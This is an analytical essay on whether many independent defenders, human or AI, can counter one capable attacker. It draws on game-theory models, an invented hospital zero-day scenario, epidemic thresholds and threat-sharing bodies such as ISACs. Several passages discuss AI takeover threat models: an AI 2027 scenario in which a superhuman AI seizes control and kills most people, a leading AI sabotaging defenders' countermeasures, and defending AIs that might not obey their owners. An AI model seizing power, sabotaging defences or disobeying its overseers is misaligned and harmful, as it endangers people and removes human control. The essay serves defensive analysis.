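# The coordination that distributed AI defenders need to counter attacks

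## What it means for many AI defenders to face one attacker

People use defensive AI to protect computer systems, and those who depend on them, from attack. It searches software for flaws, watches networks for intruders and drafts repairs. Hospitals, banks, software companies and government agencies each run their own, and few of them have any authority over the others. Attackers use AI too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies that found malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

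Defenders are the organisations, people and AI agents that protect systems or people. A capable attacker is one person, group, state or AI system that can plan and carry out attacks on many targets under unified control. Some prominent technologists believe that many separate defenders will contain such an attacker almost automatically, because well-meaning users of AI will outnumber hostile ones and be better equipped.

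### The claim that good AI will contain bad AI

In January 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME that society should spread AI as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad actors trail behind, and "then it's my good AI against your bad AI." If someone built a badly behaved system, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police and armies do with people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons while the police keep their legal monopoly, but neither he nor the interviewer said who would command the AI police.

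LeCun gives his reasons more fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He expects no sudden leap to superintelligence. He argues that each advance spreads quickly (others reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months), so nobody gets far ahead, and bad people are "not going to have superior technology to the good people". A hostile government's propaganda machine, he says, would have to get past every citizen's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. But spam filters work as well as they do partly through a form of coordination, because a few mail providers pool what they learn from millions of mailboxes.

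LeCun's argument depends more on the quality of the good side's technology than on the number of people who have it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasised numbers in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He argues that if only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had it, systems would become safer than they are today, because the AI would help "harden and update every system". He adds that defenders would have more computing power than criminals and so get more out of the same models. For the near term, Zuckerberg wants AI companies to lend engineers to the government and share unfinished models with it, so that it can find and patch flaws in critical systems early. This proposal partly concedes that wide ownership alone would not harden everything quickly.

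Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reaches a similar hope by a different argument. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Buterin wants safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge. Buterin argues that decentralised societies do well when defence is easy but tend to end in rule by the strongest when it is hard. Handing protection to a central authority does not solve this, in Buterin's view, because that authority is often the source of the danger.

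Buterin gives the example of a pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects the virus. Instructions for making a vaccine are expected within weeks. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to stop the spread because most buildings already have good air filters. Nobody commands this response, but it still requires one person to publish the sequence, another to write the update, and enough people to act on the testers' results.

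Six months later, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences don't improve. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission eighteenfold, which Buterin reckons is enough to stop even measles.

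Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about software security than most security experts. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find many bugs. But once such tools are openly available, developers can run them on their code before releasing it, and he expects defence to have a strong advantage in the long run. Defenders also don't need to win outright, since a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a strong position from trying.

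All of this depends on three conditions that Buterin states. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. Second, that AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once. Third, it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. The second condition is harder to meet than one might expect from the number of defenders, because an attacker who knows of a fault in a program can attack a thousand cities that run it almost as easily as one.

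### Why numbers may not be enough

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute answered Zuckerberg within days in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He likens the argument to the American slogan about good guys with guns, and calls a stable balance between a law-abiding majority and a malicious minority "far from assured". Cold War strategists spent whole careers studying stability between two main players, and here there would be 8.3 billion. Even if a stable state exists, reaching it may involve a period of very damaging attacks. Wroe adds that anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) can strip out its safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* likewise treats the loss of any gatekeeping against criminals as the tradeoff for models that truly belong to their users.

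The replies to Buterin came from people who think about much stronger AI. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular line of attack, but questioned who would do the preparing. Kokotajlo thought power would probably be too concentrated by then, and that defenders six months behind the leading AI would probably lose, since the leading AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied in the same discussion that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, even for an AI planning a takeover, so a six-month lag seemed tolerable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had built one in advance to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis.

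Abram Demski raised a difficulty in that discussion that would arise even without superintelligence. Even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Ordinary security has the same problem. If a thousand hospitals rent the same model, they all share its blind spots. The defending AI also might not obey its owner. Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised Zuckerberg's essay for recasting AI safety as a question of how power is spread, when the more basic worry is whether people can control the systems at all.

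Defenders have different owners, budgets and information, and are subject to different laws, while an attacker who finds a way into one hospital can try it on the next within minutes without asking anybody. One hospital's lawyers may forbid it to share network records. A software company may have commercial reasons to say little about a flaw. A small clinic may leave a repair waiting for months because it employs nobody to install it. An intruder must stay hidden through every stage of an attack, while a single sighting is enough to start a response. This gives defenders an advantage inside one organisation, but it extends to many organisations only if the one that spots the intruder tells the others.

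An attacker with a single will is also an idealisation. Members of criminal groups quarrel and leak information, and each new member could inform on the rest. One AI system running many copies of itself may come closer to having a single will.

LeCun compared defensive AIs to police and armies, which work under legal limits that an outlaw ignores. A defensive AI that does what its owner wants must also obey the laws that bind its owner, so it may have no right to stop a hostile AI even when it is able to. A private security company's AI can legally do little outside its clients' own machines. Police can act only in their own territory and only after someone has broken a law, so they could not stop an AI that gained power by persuasion alone. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. A hostile AI can break into servers and hire people with stolen money. Obeying the law does give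 defenders some advantages, including public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, but nobody knows whether these make up for the limits on what they can do.

### An invented attack on a hospital network

Four hundred hospitals use the same remote-access program, which lets doctors log in from home. The program has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. A badly formed login request makes it return the password of whoever logged in last. An attacker's AI finds the flaw and writes an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability. This one is a short script that sends the bad request and collects the passwords. The program's *maintainer*, the company responsible for it, does not yet know about the flaw and has no fix. That makes the flaw a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maintainer has a fix.

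At two in the morning the attacker enters the first hospital, copies patient records and begins to encrypt the appointment system. At 2:40 the hospital's defensive AI flags data leaving for an unfamiliar address and cuts the connection, but by then the attacker is in the second hospital. The first hospital now has two *indicators*, or shareable signs of the attack: the address and the digital fingerprint of a file the attacker left behind. Any other hospital that blocks the address and searches for the file is immediately safer, but only until the attacker rents a new address and alters the file. Lasting protection requires a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability.

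The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop the attack. Say the attacker pays $50,000 to find the flaw and write the exploit, and $100 for each hospital after that, or $90,000 for all four hundred. If every hospital has to discover the flaw for itself, at $50,000 apiece, the defenders' bill comes to $20 million, more than 220 times the attacker's. If one hospital discovers it and the other 399 pay $500 each to block the address and install the patch, the bill is about $250,000, less than three times the attacker's. The software and the AI are identical in both sums. (The prices are invented, and formal models of joint defence treat the matter with more care.)

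AI can make both attack and defence easier. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes how AI reduces the skill, money and time needed to exploit a flaw, which favours ordinary criminals, but also enables more people to do a security researcher's work. Large companies with security staff will benefit first, while small clinics, local governments and half-abandoned software projects stay easy to break into, so an average across all defenders would hide these differences.

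### The chain from one detection to protection for everyone

Protecting the other hospitals after the 2:40 alarm requires several tasks, most of which the first hospital cannot do by itself.

| Step | In the hospital case | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The first hospital's AI flags the outgoing data. | The attacker works through all 400 hospitals unseen. |
| Warn | The hospital sends its indicators to the others. | Every hospital meets the attack as if it were the first. |
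| Report the flaw | Investigators work out how the attacker got in and tell the maintainer. | Hospitals block one address after another while the way in stays open. |
| Check and rank | The maintainer, or a body acting for many maintainers, confirms the report, merges duplicates and moves it up the queue. | A true and urgent report waits behind false and trivial ones. |
| Fix | The maintainer writes and tests a patch. | Knowledge of the flaw spreads, to other attackers as well, and nobody can close it. |
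| Install everywhere | All 400 hospitals apply the patch. | The attacker moves on to the ones that have not. |
| Act against the attacker | Authorities seize the attacker's servers or make arrests. | The attacker keeps the money and the tools, and looks for another flaw. |

The steps do not run in strict order. Defenders can send out warnings while investigators are still looking for the flaw, which allows more time for the slower work on a patch. Protecting networks with a patch takes five steps (detect, report, check, fix, install). If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, all five would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfect detection would raise that only to 66%. A better detector helps the network of the defender who buys it much more than it helps other networks.

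Two measures capture most of what can go wrong. *Warning delay* is the time from the first detection of an attack to when other defenders can get protection against it. *Coverage* is the share of defenders that apply a protection once it is available. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, 60% coverage was enough because a virus dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but a human or AI attacker can look for the remaining 40%.

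### Why cybersecurity and public health supply the evidence

No one has yet seen a large population of AI defenders face a single, far more capable AI, and the arguments on both sides of the *AI 2027* dispute are speculative, as Buterin says. But cybersecurity and public health have dealt with the underlying problem for decades. In both fields, many independent bodies with no common commander face a threat that can reach all of them, and the first to see it has to tell the others. Both have built institutions for most of the steps from detection to protection, and those institutions have failed often enough to provide lessons. Buterin also discusses disease and hacking together. Public health is more useful for studying how to detect threats and share information than how to outwit an opponent, because a natural virus does not deliberately adapt to warnings. Most of the evidence therefore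 comes from cyber attacks, where the opponent is deliberate, incidents are frequent and both sides already use AI.

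## When more defenders help and when they do not

Each new defender might notice an attack, but it is also another target. Whether a larger group is safer depends on how its members' efforts combine. Economists studied this in military alliances before studying it in computers.

### Three ways efforts can add up

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who contributed nothing to it. Economists traditionally assumed that its amount is the sum of what the members contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only what its smallest contributor provides, just as a chain holds only what its weakest link can bear. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets what its largest contributor provides, as when many people try to make one discovery that would help them all.

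Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems. The chance that a system works rises with a quantity F, which depends on the efforts x₁ to xₙ of the n people who look after it:

- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: F = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- Best shot: F = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Varian compares this to a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on all the labour that went into it, or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

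Each defender keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost more than the extra reliability is worth to that defender. Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−F), and three hospitals each value a working system at 100 but pay 5, 10 and 20 per unit of effort because their staff differ in skill. A hospital working alone would stop when the chance of failure had fallen to its cost divided by 100, which is 5%, 10% or 20%. Under total effort, the first hospital works until the chance of failure is 5%, and the other two free ride, doing nothing because more effort would cost them more than it is worth to them. The best-shot rule leads to the same outcome. Under the weakest-link rule, any effort beyond that of the hospital doing the least is wasted, so all three match the third hospital and the chance of failure is 20%.

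If a fourth hospital joins with expert staff and a cost of 2, the chance of failure falls from 5% to 2% under total effort or best shot and stays at 20% under weakest link. If the fourth member is instead a small clinic with a cost of 50, the chance of failure stays at 5% under the first two rules and rises from 20% to 50% under weakest link. Varian proves that when members' costs differ, a growing group becomes more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

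Free riding follows a different pattern. In the example, the hospitals together value the system at 300, so before the fourth joined they would have done best as a group to cut failure to 1.7% under total effort and 11.7% under weakest link, but they fall short in both cases. If the hospitals were identical, the shortfall would remain under total effort but disappear under weakest link, where anyone who shirks lowers the result for everybody, including themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Members who can't do better are therefore probably a bigger problem for a weakest-link group than members who free ride.

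The steps that follow an attack on the hospitals fall under different rules.

| Step | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Best shot | One sighting is enough, provided the others hear of it. |
| Find the flaw | Best shot | One good report lets the maintainer start work. |
| Check and rank reports | Total effort | Reviewers' hours add up. |
| Write the patch | Best shot | One good patch serves every user. |
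| Install the patch | Closer to weakest link | The attacker can look for whoever has not installed it. |

Installation is only "closer to" weakest link because the harm from one missed patch depends on what the hospitals share. A clinic that skips the patch loses only its own records if the hospitals share nothing but a brand of software, but it may let the intruder into all of them if they share a records network.

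*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) applies the two extreme rules to opposite sides of one contest. The attackers are a best-shot group, which needs only one success, while the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member. In equilibrium, only one attacker makes any effort, and every defender makes the same effort. If both sides value the prize equally, each defender spends a quarter of its value, the attacker spends the same, and the attacker wins half the time. Four hundred defenders would therefore spend, in total, four hundred times as much as the attacker for even odds. Chowdhury and Topolyan point out that the roles can reverse. Intelligence agencies hunting a terrorist network form the best-shot group, because any agency that uncovers one plot may expose the whole network. An intruder working through four hundred hospitals is in both positions,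 because it needs only one weak hospital to get in but has to stay hidden in all of them.

The remedies for underinvestment also depend on how efforts combine. Varian finds that where efforts add up, it is enough to charge everyone else's losses to the member who can prevent failure most cheaply. Where security depends on the weakest link, that does not always work, and a court has to set a standard of care and charge whoever falls below it.

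### When a careless neighbour makes care less worthwhile

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that depends on what other firms do. In its main example, an airline can screen all its own passengers' luggage and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

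Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with two identical airlines. A loss costs 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of a loss from its own bags, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185 and removes only the risk from the airline's own bags. Its expected costs are:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
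| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Screening saves an airline 15 if the other airline also screens, but loses it 5 if the other does not. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both screen and pay 185 each, and one in which neither screens and each has an expected loss of 280. An airline in the worse outcome cannot gain by screening alone, because screening is worth 200 when the other airline screens but only 180 when it does not, since in one case out of ten the other airline's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway.

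Computer networks can be worse than airports in this respect. An intruder can go from one machine to all the others, whereas a suitcase goes onto only one plane, so adding airlines dilutes the danger from each careless one. If every unprotected neighbour brought its own 10% risk, protection worth 200 to an isolated firm would be worth about 70 to a firm with ten such neighbours and about 1 to a firm with fifty. The incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

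That conclusion depends on Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that one disaster is as bad as several, which fits planes better than hospitals. A plane can blow up only once, but a hospital that has lost its patient records to one intruder can still lose its appointment system to another. The more the damage accumulates, the more value a hospital's own protection retains.

When there are two stable outcomes, a group can sometimes move everyone from the bad one to the good one. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) describes the smallest coalition whose investment makes it worthwhile for everyone else to invest, and shows that it is also the cheapest such coalition. If hospitals face two such outcomes, an agreement among a few large hospital chains might be enough to get the rest to invest.

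Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, reach a less hopeful conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model institutions connected by a network along which a break-in can spread, weakening at each step. Each institution chooses how much to spend on prevention. It counts the harm to itself, including harm that spreads outwards and comes back, but ignores the harm it passes to others. They prove that every institution with a path to any other spends too little, and that the shortfall is proportional to its total reach through all the paths in the network.

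Suppose a software supplier can pass an intruder on to four hospitals, at half strength each, and the hospitals cannot pass one back or to each other. When the supplier removes a unit of risk from itself, it also removes half a unit from each hospital, so the group's total risk falls by three units. The supplier counts only its own unit, so it will do a third of the prevention that would be best for the group. The hospitals endanger nobody else, so they do the right amount. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, with 200 firms and made-up parameters, a rule that forced each firm up to its ideal level of prevention cut expected harm across the system by 39%.

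In this model a coalition cannot tip other firms into investing, because a firm gains the same from prevention whatever its neighbours do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the gap closes only if someone cuts the connections or imposes a minimum standard, though a subsidy for the protection that each firm gives to others should also work in principle. Their result differs from Kunreuther and Heal's because harms add up in their model, while Kunreuther and Heal cap the damage at one disaster. Real networks probably fall in between. A meeting of large firms may persuade some others to invest, but a supplier with hundreds of customers will still have too little reason to protect them.

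### What changes as both sides spend more

AI gives attackers and defenders better tools at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides increase their effort. Suppose a program contains F flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, while the defender finds and removes D. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

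zero-days = A × (1 − D/F)

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again when each finds eight, and none when both find all ten. Growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, and helps the defender later, because the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land warfare, where a wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

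The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula suggests. The argument leaves it unclear whether better automated flaw-finding tools would favour attackers or defenders in the near term. If defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones, they would gain a decisive advantage, which Buterin expects in the long run.

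However, "the defender" in this model means everyone with an interest in patching. A flaw found by one hospital therefore counts as patched in all of them, which leaves out the problem of coordination. Suppose the program has ten flaws, the attacker knows all of them, and four hospitals each find two or three, with no overlap. If the hospitals pool their findings and install every patch, the attacker has no flaws left to use. If each hospital fixes only the flaws it found itself, the attacker can still use seven or eight against each one.

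In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) object that many organisations do not respond to rising threats. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone argue that such firms have bet that they are not worth attacking. The bet made some sense while skilled attackers were scarce, but AI makes each extra attack cheaper. For an organisation that never installs patches, D is zero whatever the rest of the world discovers, so it never reaches the stage at which more investment favours defence.

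### A worked model of one attacker and ten thousand targets

The model in this part is an illustration, with invented numbers. An attacker uses one method on N targets in turn, at a rate of r an hour. Each target detects the attack with probability p, independently of the others, and a target that detects the attack stops it. If nobody shares anything, the expected number of victims is

N(1 − p)

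With sharing, the first target to detect the attack starts a process that protects the others. The protection becomes available after the warning delay T, and a share c of the remaining targets, the coverage, apply it. The expected number of victims is then about

(1 − p)/p + (1 − p)rT + (1 − c)(1 − p)(N − 1/p − rT)

The first term is the number of victims before anybody notices the attack. On average the first detection comes at target number 1/p, so if p is 2%, about 49 targets fall before the fiftieth detects the attack. The second term is the number of targets the attacker reaches before the warning arrives. The third is the number the attacker reaches after the warning arrives that have not applied the protection. The formula holds only if the warning arrives before the attacker has finished, that is, if 1/p + rT is less than N.

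Take 10,000 targets, a detection chance of 2% and an attacker who hits 50 targets an hour. Without sharing there are 9,800 victims. With sharing, the results are:

| Warning delay | Coverage | Victims before detection | Victims during the delay | Victims afterwards | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 90% | 49 | 1,176 | 858 | 2,080 |
| 24 hours | 99% | 49 | 1,176 | 86 | 1,310 |
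| 1 hour | 90% | 49 | 49 | 970 | 1,070 |
| 1 hour | 99% | 49 | 49 | 97 | 195 |

Even slow and incomplete sharing prevents almost four-fifths of the damage, although every detector is poor. With that sharing in place, better detectors add little. With a 24-hour delay and 90% coverage, doubling p to 4% would reduce victims only from about 2,080 to about 2,020.

Whether defenders gain more from faster warnings or wider installation depends on what they have already fixed. With a 24-hour warning delay and 90% installation coverage, cutting the delay to an hour saves about 1,010 targets, and raising coverage to 99% saves about 770. Once the delay is down to an hour, eliminating it would save only 44 more, while raising coverage to 99% would save more than 870.

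The attacker needs 200 hours, or a little over eight days, to get through the whole list. Fewer than a third of the British firms promised to install updates within two weeks, and even a firm that kept that promise could be too late. In an attack like this one, early protection has to come from something quicker than a patch, such as blocking an address.

When defenders share warnings, a smaller proportion of them become victims in larger groups. If warnings take 24 hours to arrive and coverage is 90%, a group of 1,000 gains nothing from sharing, because the attacker finishes in 20 hours. About 21% become victims in a group of 10,000, and about 11% in a group of 100,000. The proportion falls because the number of victims before the warning arrives stays the same, while more defenders benefit from the warning. Without sharing, 98% become victims at every group size.

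But a larger group may also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee compare an attack on a shared system, whose payoff grows with the number of users, with an attack on a single user, whose payoff does not. Above some number of users, the shared system becomes the better target. In their illustration, that happens at about 36 users for an attacker who wants money and fears punishment, and at about 5 for one who mainly wants to cause damage. They therefore propose hardening the shared system itself and making attacks on it more costly for the attacker.

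### Where sharing stops helping

In the model, an attacker can defeat sharing by moving fast. With a 24-hour delay, an attacker who can hit more than about 415 targets an hour will usually finish before the warning arrives. Cutting the delay to one hour raises that threshold to about 9,950 targets an hour. An attacker who strikes everyone at once hits 9,800 victims however good the sharing is. A spy who wants to stay in a network for years would give up secrecy by entering ten thousand networks in one night, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to do damage.

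The attacker can also change methods. Suppose the attacker has ten methods, uses each on 1,000 targets, and a warning about one does not help against the others. The defenders then have to make a separate first detection for each method. With a one-hour delay and 99% coverage, the number of victims rises from 195 to about 1,070. If every target faces a new method, warnings protect nobody and the number of victims returns to 9,800. Sharing warnings works best when new methods are expensive to develop, and AI that writes exploits cheaply lowers that cost.

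A large gap in ability does the most harm, because it can push p towards zero. In the table below, the delay stays at one hour and coverage at 99%, and only the chance that a given target detects the attack decreases. The simple formula doesn't work for the last two rows, so those figures are averages over every point at which the first detection might occur, including the possibility of no detection.

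| Chance that one target detects the attack | Chance that none of 10,000 does | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Practically zero | 195 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1,140 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 6,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9,500 |

Having more defenders can make up for a surprisingly large gap in capability. Defenders who each miss 999 attacks out of 1,000 still keep almost 90% of the group safe if they share well. But the protection collapses once 1/p, where p is each defender's chance of detecting an attack, is about as large as the group. If the attacker then becomes ten times harder to detect, the group needs ten times as many defenders to compensate. The defenders must also fail independently, and those who rent the same AI model may not. Kokotajlo's claim that defenders six months behind the leading AI would probably lose amounts to a guess that six months is enough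 to make 1/p about as large as the group, which nobody has measured. A much more capable attacker would probably also be faster and have more methods, so all three kinds of failure would occur together.

When detection fails, defenders have to rely on measures that work without it, such as removing a program's access to systems it doesn't need. Nagaraj and Lee model a defender who divides a fixed budget between detection and this kind of prevention. Above a certain threshold of attacker ability, the best share for detection is zero, because only prevention reduces the catastrophic harm in their model. They also assume that spending on detection drives attackers towards methods nobody can detect, which lowers the threshold. But that part of their model has only one defender, so it leaves out the value of warning others, which is most of the value of detection in the case of the ten thousand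 targets.

In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on which side has the lower cost of effort relative to its prize. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter it. If the attacker does, it keeps up the pressure and the defender has to do everything possible. A small difference between the two ratios can therefore greatly change how much each side has to do.

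### Attacks that spread from victim to victim

So far the attacker has picked the targets one by one. Some attacks, like infectious diseases, use each victim to reach the next. A worm, for example, is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases that one case causes, when nobody is immune, R0 (pronounced "R nought"). If a share s of the population is immune, each case causes R0 × (1 − s) new ones. An outbreak shrinks when this is below one, which means when

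s > 1 − 1/R0

This is the herd immunity threshold. It is 50% if R0 is 2, 80% if R0 is 5, and 94% if R0 is 18, the value that matches Buterin's eighteenfold cut in transmission for measles. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, 60% of people cooperate, which would be enough for any R0 below 2.5 if masks and staying at home worked perfectly.

Above the herd immunity threshold, people without immunity are fairly safe too, because an outbreak dies out before it reaches most of them. Patching most targets doesn't protect the unpatched ones in this way when an attacker works through a list.

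The formula assumes that cases meet others at random, that immunity is complete and spread evenly through the population, and that R0 stays fixed. If a patch works only 90% of the time, 89% of machines need it to stop a worm with an R0 of 5, and no level of coverage can stop one with an R0 of 18. If the unpatched machines are all in a few networks, a worm can keep spreading there even though overall coverage is above the threshold.

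Herd immunity also changes the incentives. Kunreuther and Heal note that people have no reason to get vaccinated if all their neighbours have been, since the disease can only come from another person. By contrast, an airline has more reason to screen its bags when all its partners screen theirs. Hospitals face both kinds of threat. If a worm spreads only between hospitals, the last ones to patch are tempted not to bother, but they lose that temptation if an attacker can also strike them directly.

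Assuming random spread is reasonable for viruses, but an intelligent attacker can choose where to begin. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the effect of that choice in a large network with random connections, using a branching ratio that serves the same purpose as R0. When the ratio is 2, an outbreak that begins at a random point reaches 63% of the network on average, while one that begins at a well-chosen point reaches 80%.

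The attacker can also improve the worm. If R0 is 2 and 70% of machines are immune, each infected machine infects 0.6 others on average and the outbreak dies out. An attacker who makes the worm two-thirds better at spreading raises that figure to one. Defenders who expect a deliberate opponent therefore need a margin above the threshold, and its size depends on the attacker's resources.

Dividing the network into isolated parts also limits the damage. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack with one point of entry reached 80% of an undivided network but 5% of one divided into 16 parts. An attacker who gets into all 16 parts reaches 80% again, so the division helps little if the same stolen password opens every part.

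## Sharing warnings of attacks

The best-known organisations for passing warnings between defenders are *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers* (ISACs), through which member companies and agencies in one sector exchange news of attacks. They began with a directive that President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the United States' banks, power grids and telephone networks, and the directive encouraged them to share what they knew about threats. Financial firms founded the Financial Services ISAC, or FS-ISAC, the following year. Energy, health care, information technology and other sectors have since set up their own. An ISAC can advise its members, but it cannot require them to send a warning or act on one.

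### How one bank's warning reaches the others

Suppose an employee at a bank opens a false invoice, and a program hidden in the file starts sending documents to an unfamiliar address. The bank's defensive AI cuts the connection. It now has several indicators of the attack, including the address, the file's fingerprint and the web domain the invoice came from.

Before telling anyone, the bank removes details that could identify its customers, its staff or itself. The email that carried the invoice includes the employee's name, and the network log that shows the hostile address also lists the bank's internal machines, which would help another intruder. US law shields companies from lawsuits over such sharing, but only if they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. A bank that fears embarrassment can send its report to FS-ISAC anonymously.

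The bank then uses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely recipients may share the warning. The protocol is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | The same people, and those of the organisation's clients who need it |
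| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, but members follow them because those who ignore them stop receiving warnings. The choice of label affects how many organizations a warning can reach. A security company that guards two hundred small credit unions can pass on a warning to all of them if the bank marks it AMBER, but must keep it to itself if the bank marks it AMBER+STRICT. Under either label, a hospital that the attacker targets next can't receive the warning unless the bank agrees to loosen the restriction.

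The bank's software also has to put the warning into a standard format that other machines can read, such as *STIX* (Structured Threat Information Expression). In STIX, each indicator has its own record, which gives the pattern to look for, when the pattern becomes valid and, ideally, when it expires. Another record describes the malicious program, and a third links the two, so that a recipient who sees the address also learns which program it is a sign of. The traffic-light label goes in the same bundle. *TAXII* (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the matching standard for delivery. FS-ISAC keeps the records on a server, and members' machines regularly check it for new ones.

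Analysts at FS-ISAC add information that a single bank lacks. They check whether other members have reported the same address and whether a known criminal group uses similar files. They also check who else uses the address. If it belongs to a hosting company with thousands of ordinary websites, a bank that blocks it may cut off its own customers. Each recipient decides whether its systems should block the address automatically, raise an alarm when it appears, or leave the warning for a person to read.

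Human work causes most of the delay in this process. Suppose the first bank needs two hours to work out what happened and six to get its lawyers' approval, the analysts need three, and a typical recipient takes thirteen to review the warning and load it. That adds up to the 24-hour delay in the earlier model of ten thousand targets. Faster transmission would save almost no time, because STIX and TAXII already deliver a warning within minutes. But if the lawyers agreed in advance on what the bank's AI may send, the delay would be six hours shorter, and at 90% coverage the attack would succeed against about 265 fewer targets.

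### How much of the threat the warnings cover

The US government runs a public version of this system called Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016. Companies and agencies can use it to exchange indicators free of charge using STIX and TAXII. In 2020 the department's inspector general found that participation and the number of indicators shared had grown, but that quality had improved little, partly because few participants contributed any indicators. In 2022 the inspector general found that most indicators still lacked the context a recipient would need to act on them. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017.

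The collapse happened partly because a major federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. Losing one contributor could shrink the programme so much because most of its hundreds of members received sightings without sending any. Varian's model predicts this free riding when one member's effort can serve everybody.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) tested whether commercial and public sources do better. It compared 47 feeds of hostile internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, measuring how much each feed contained, how much of that appeared in no other feed, how quickly entries arrived and how many were wrong. Most of the address feeds had little in common. To estimate how much they missed, the study used a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses where any incoming traffic is suspect. The feeds that listed scanning machines contained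 only a small fraction of the scanners that the telescope recorded.

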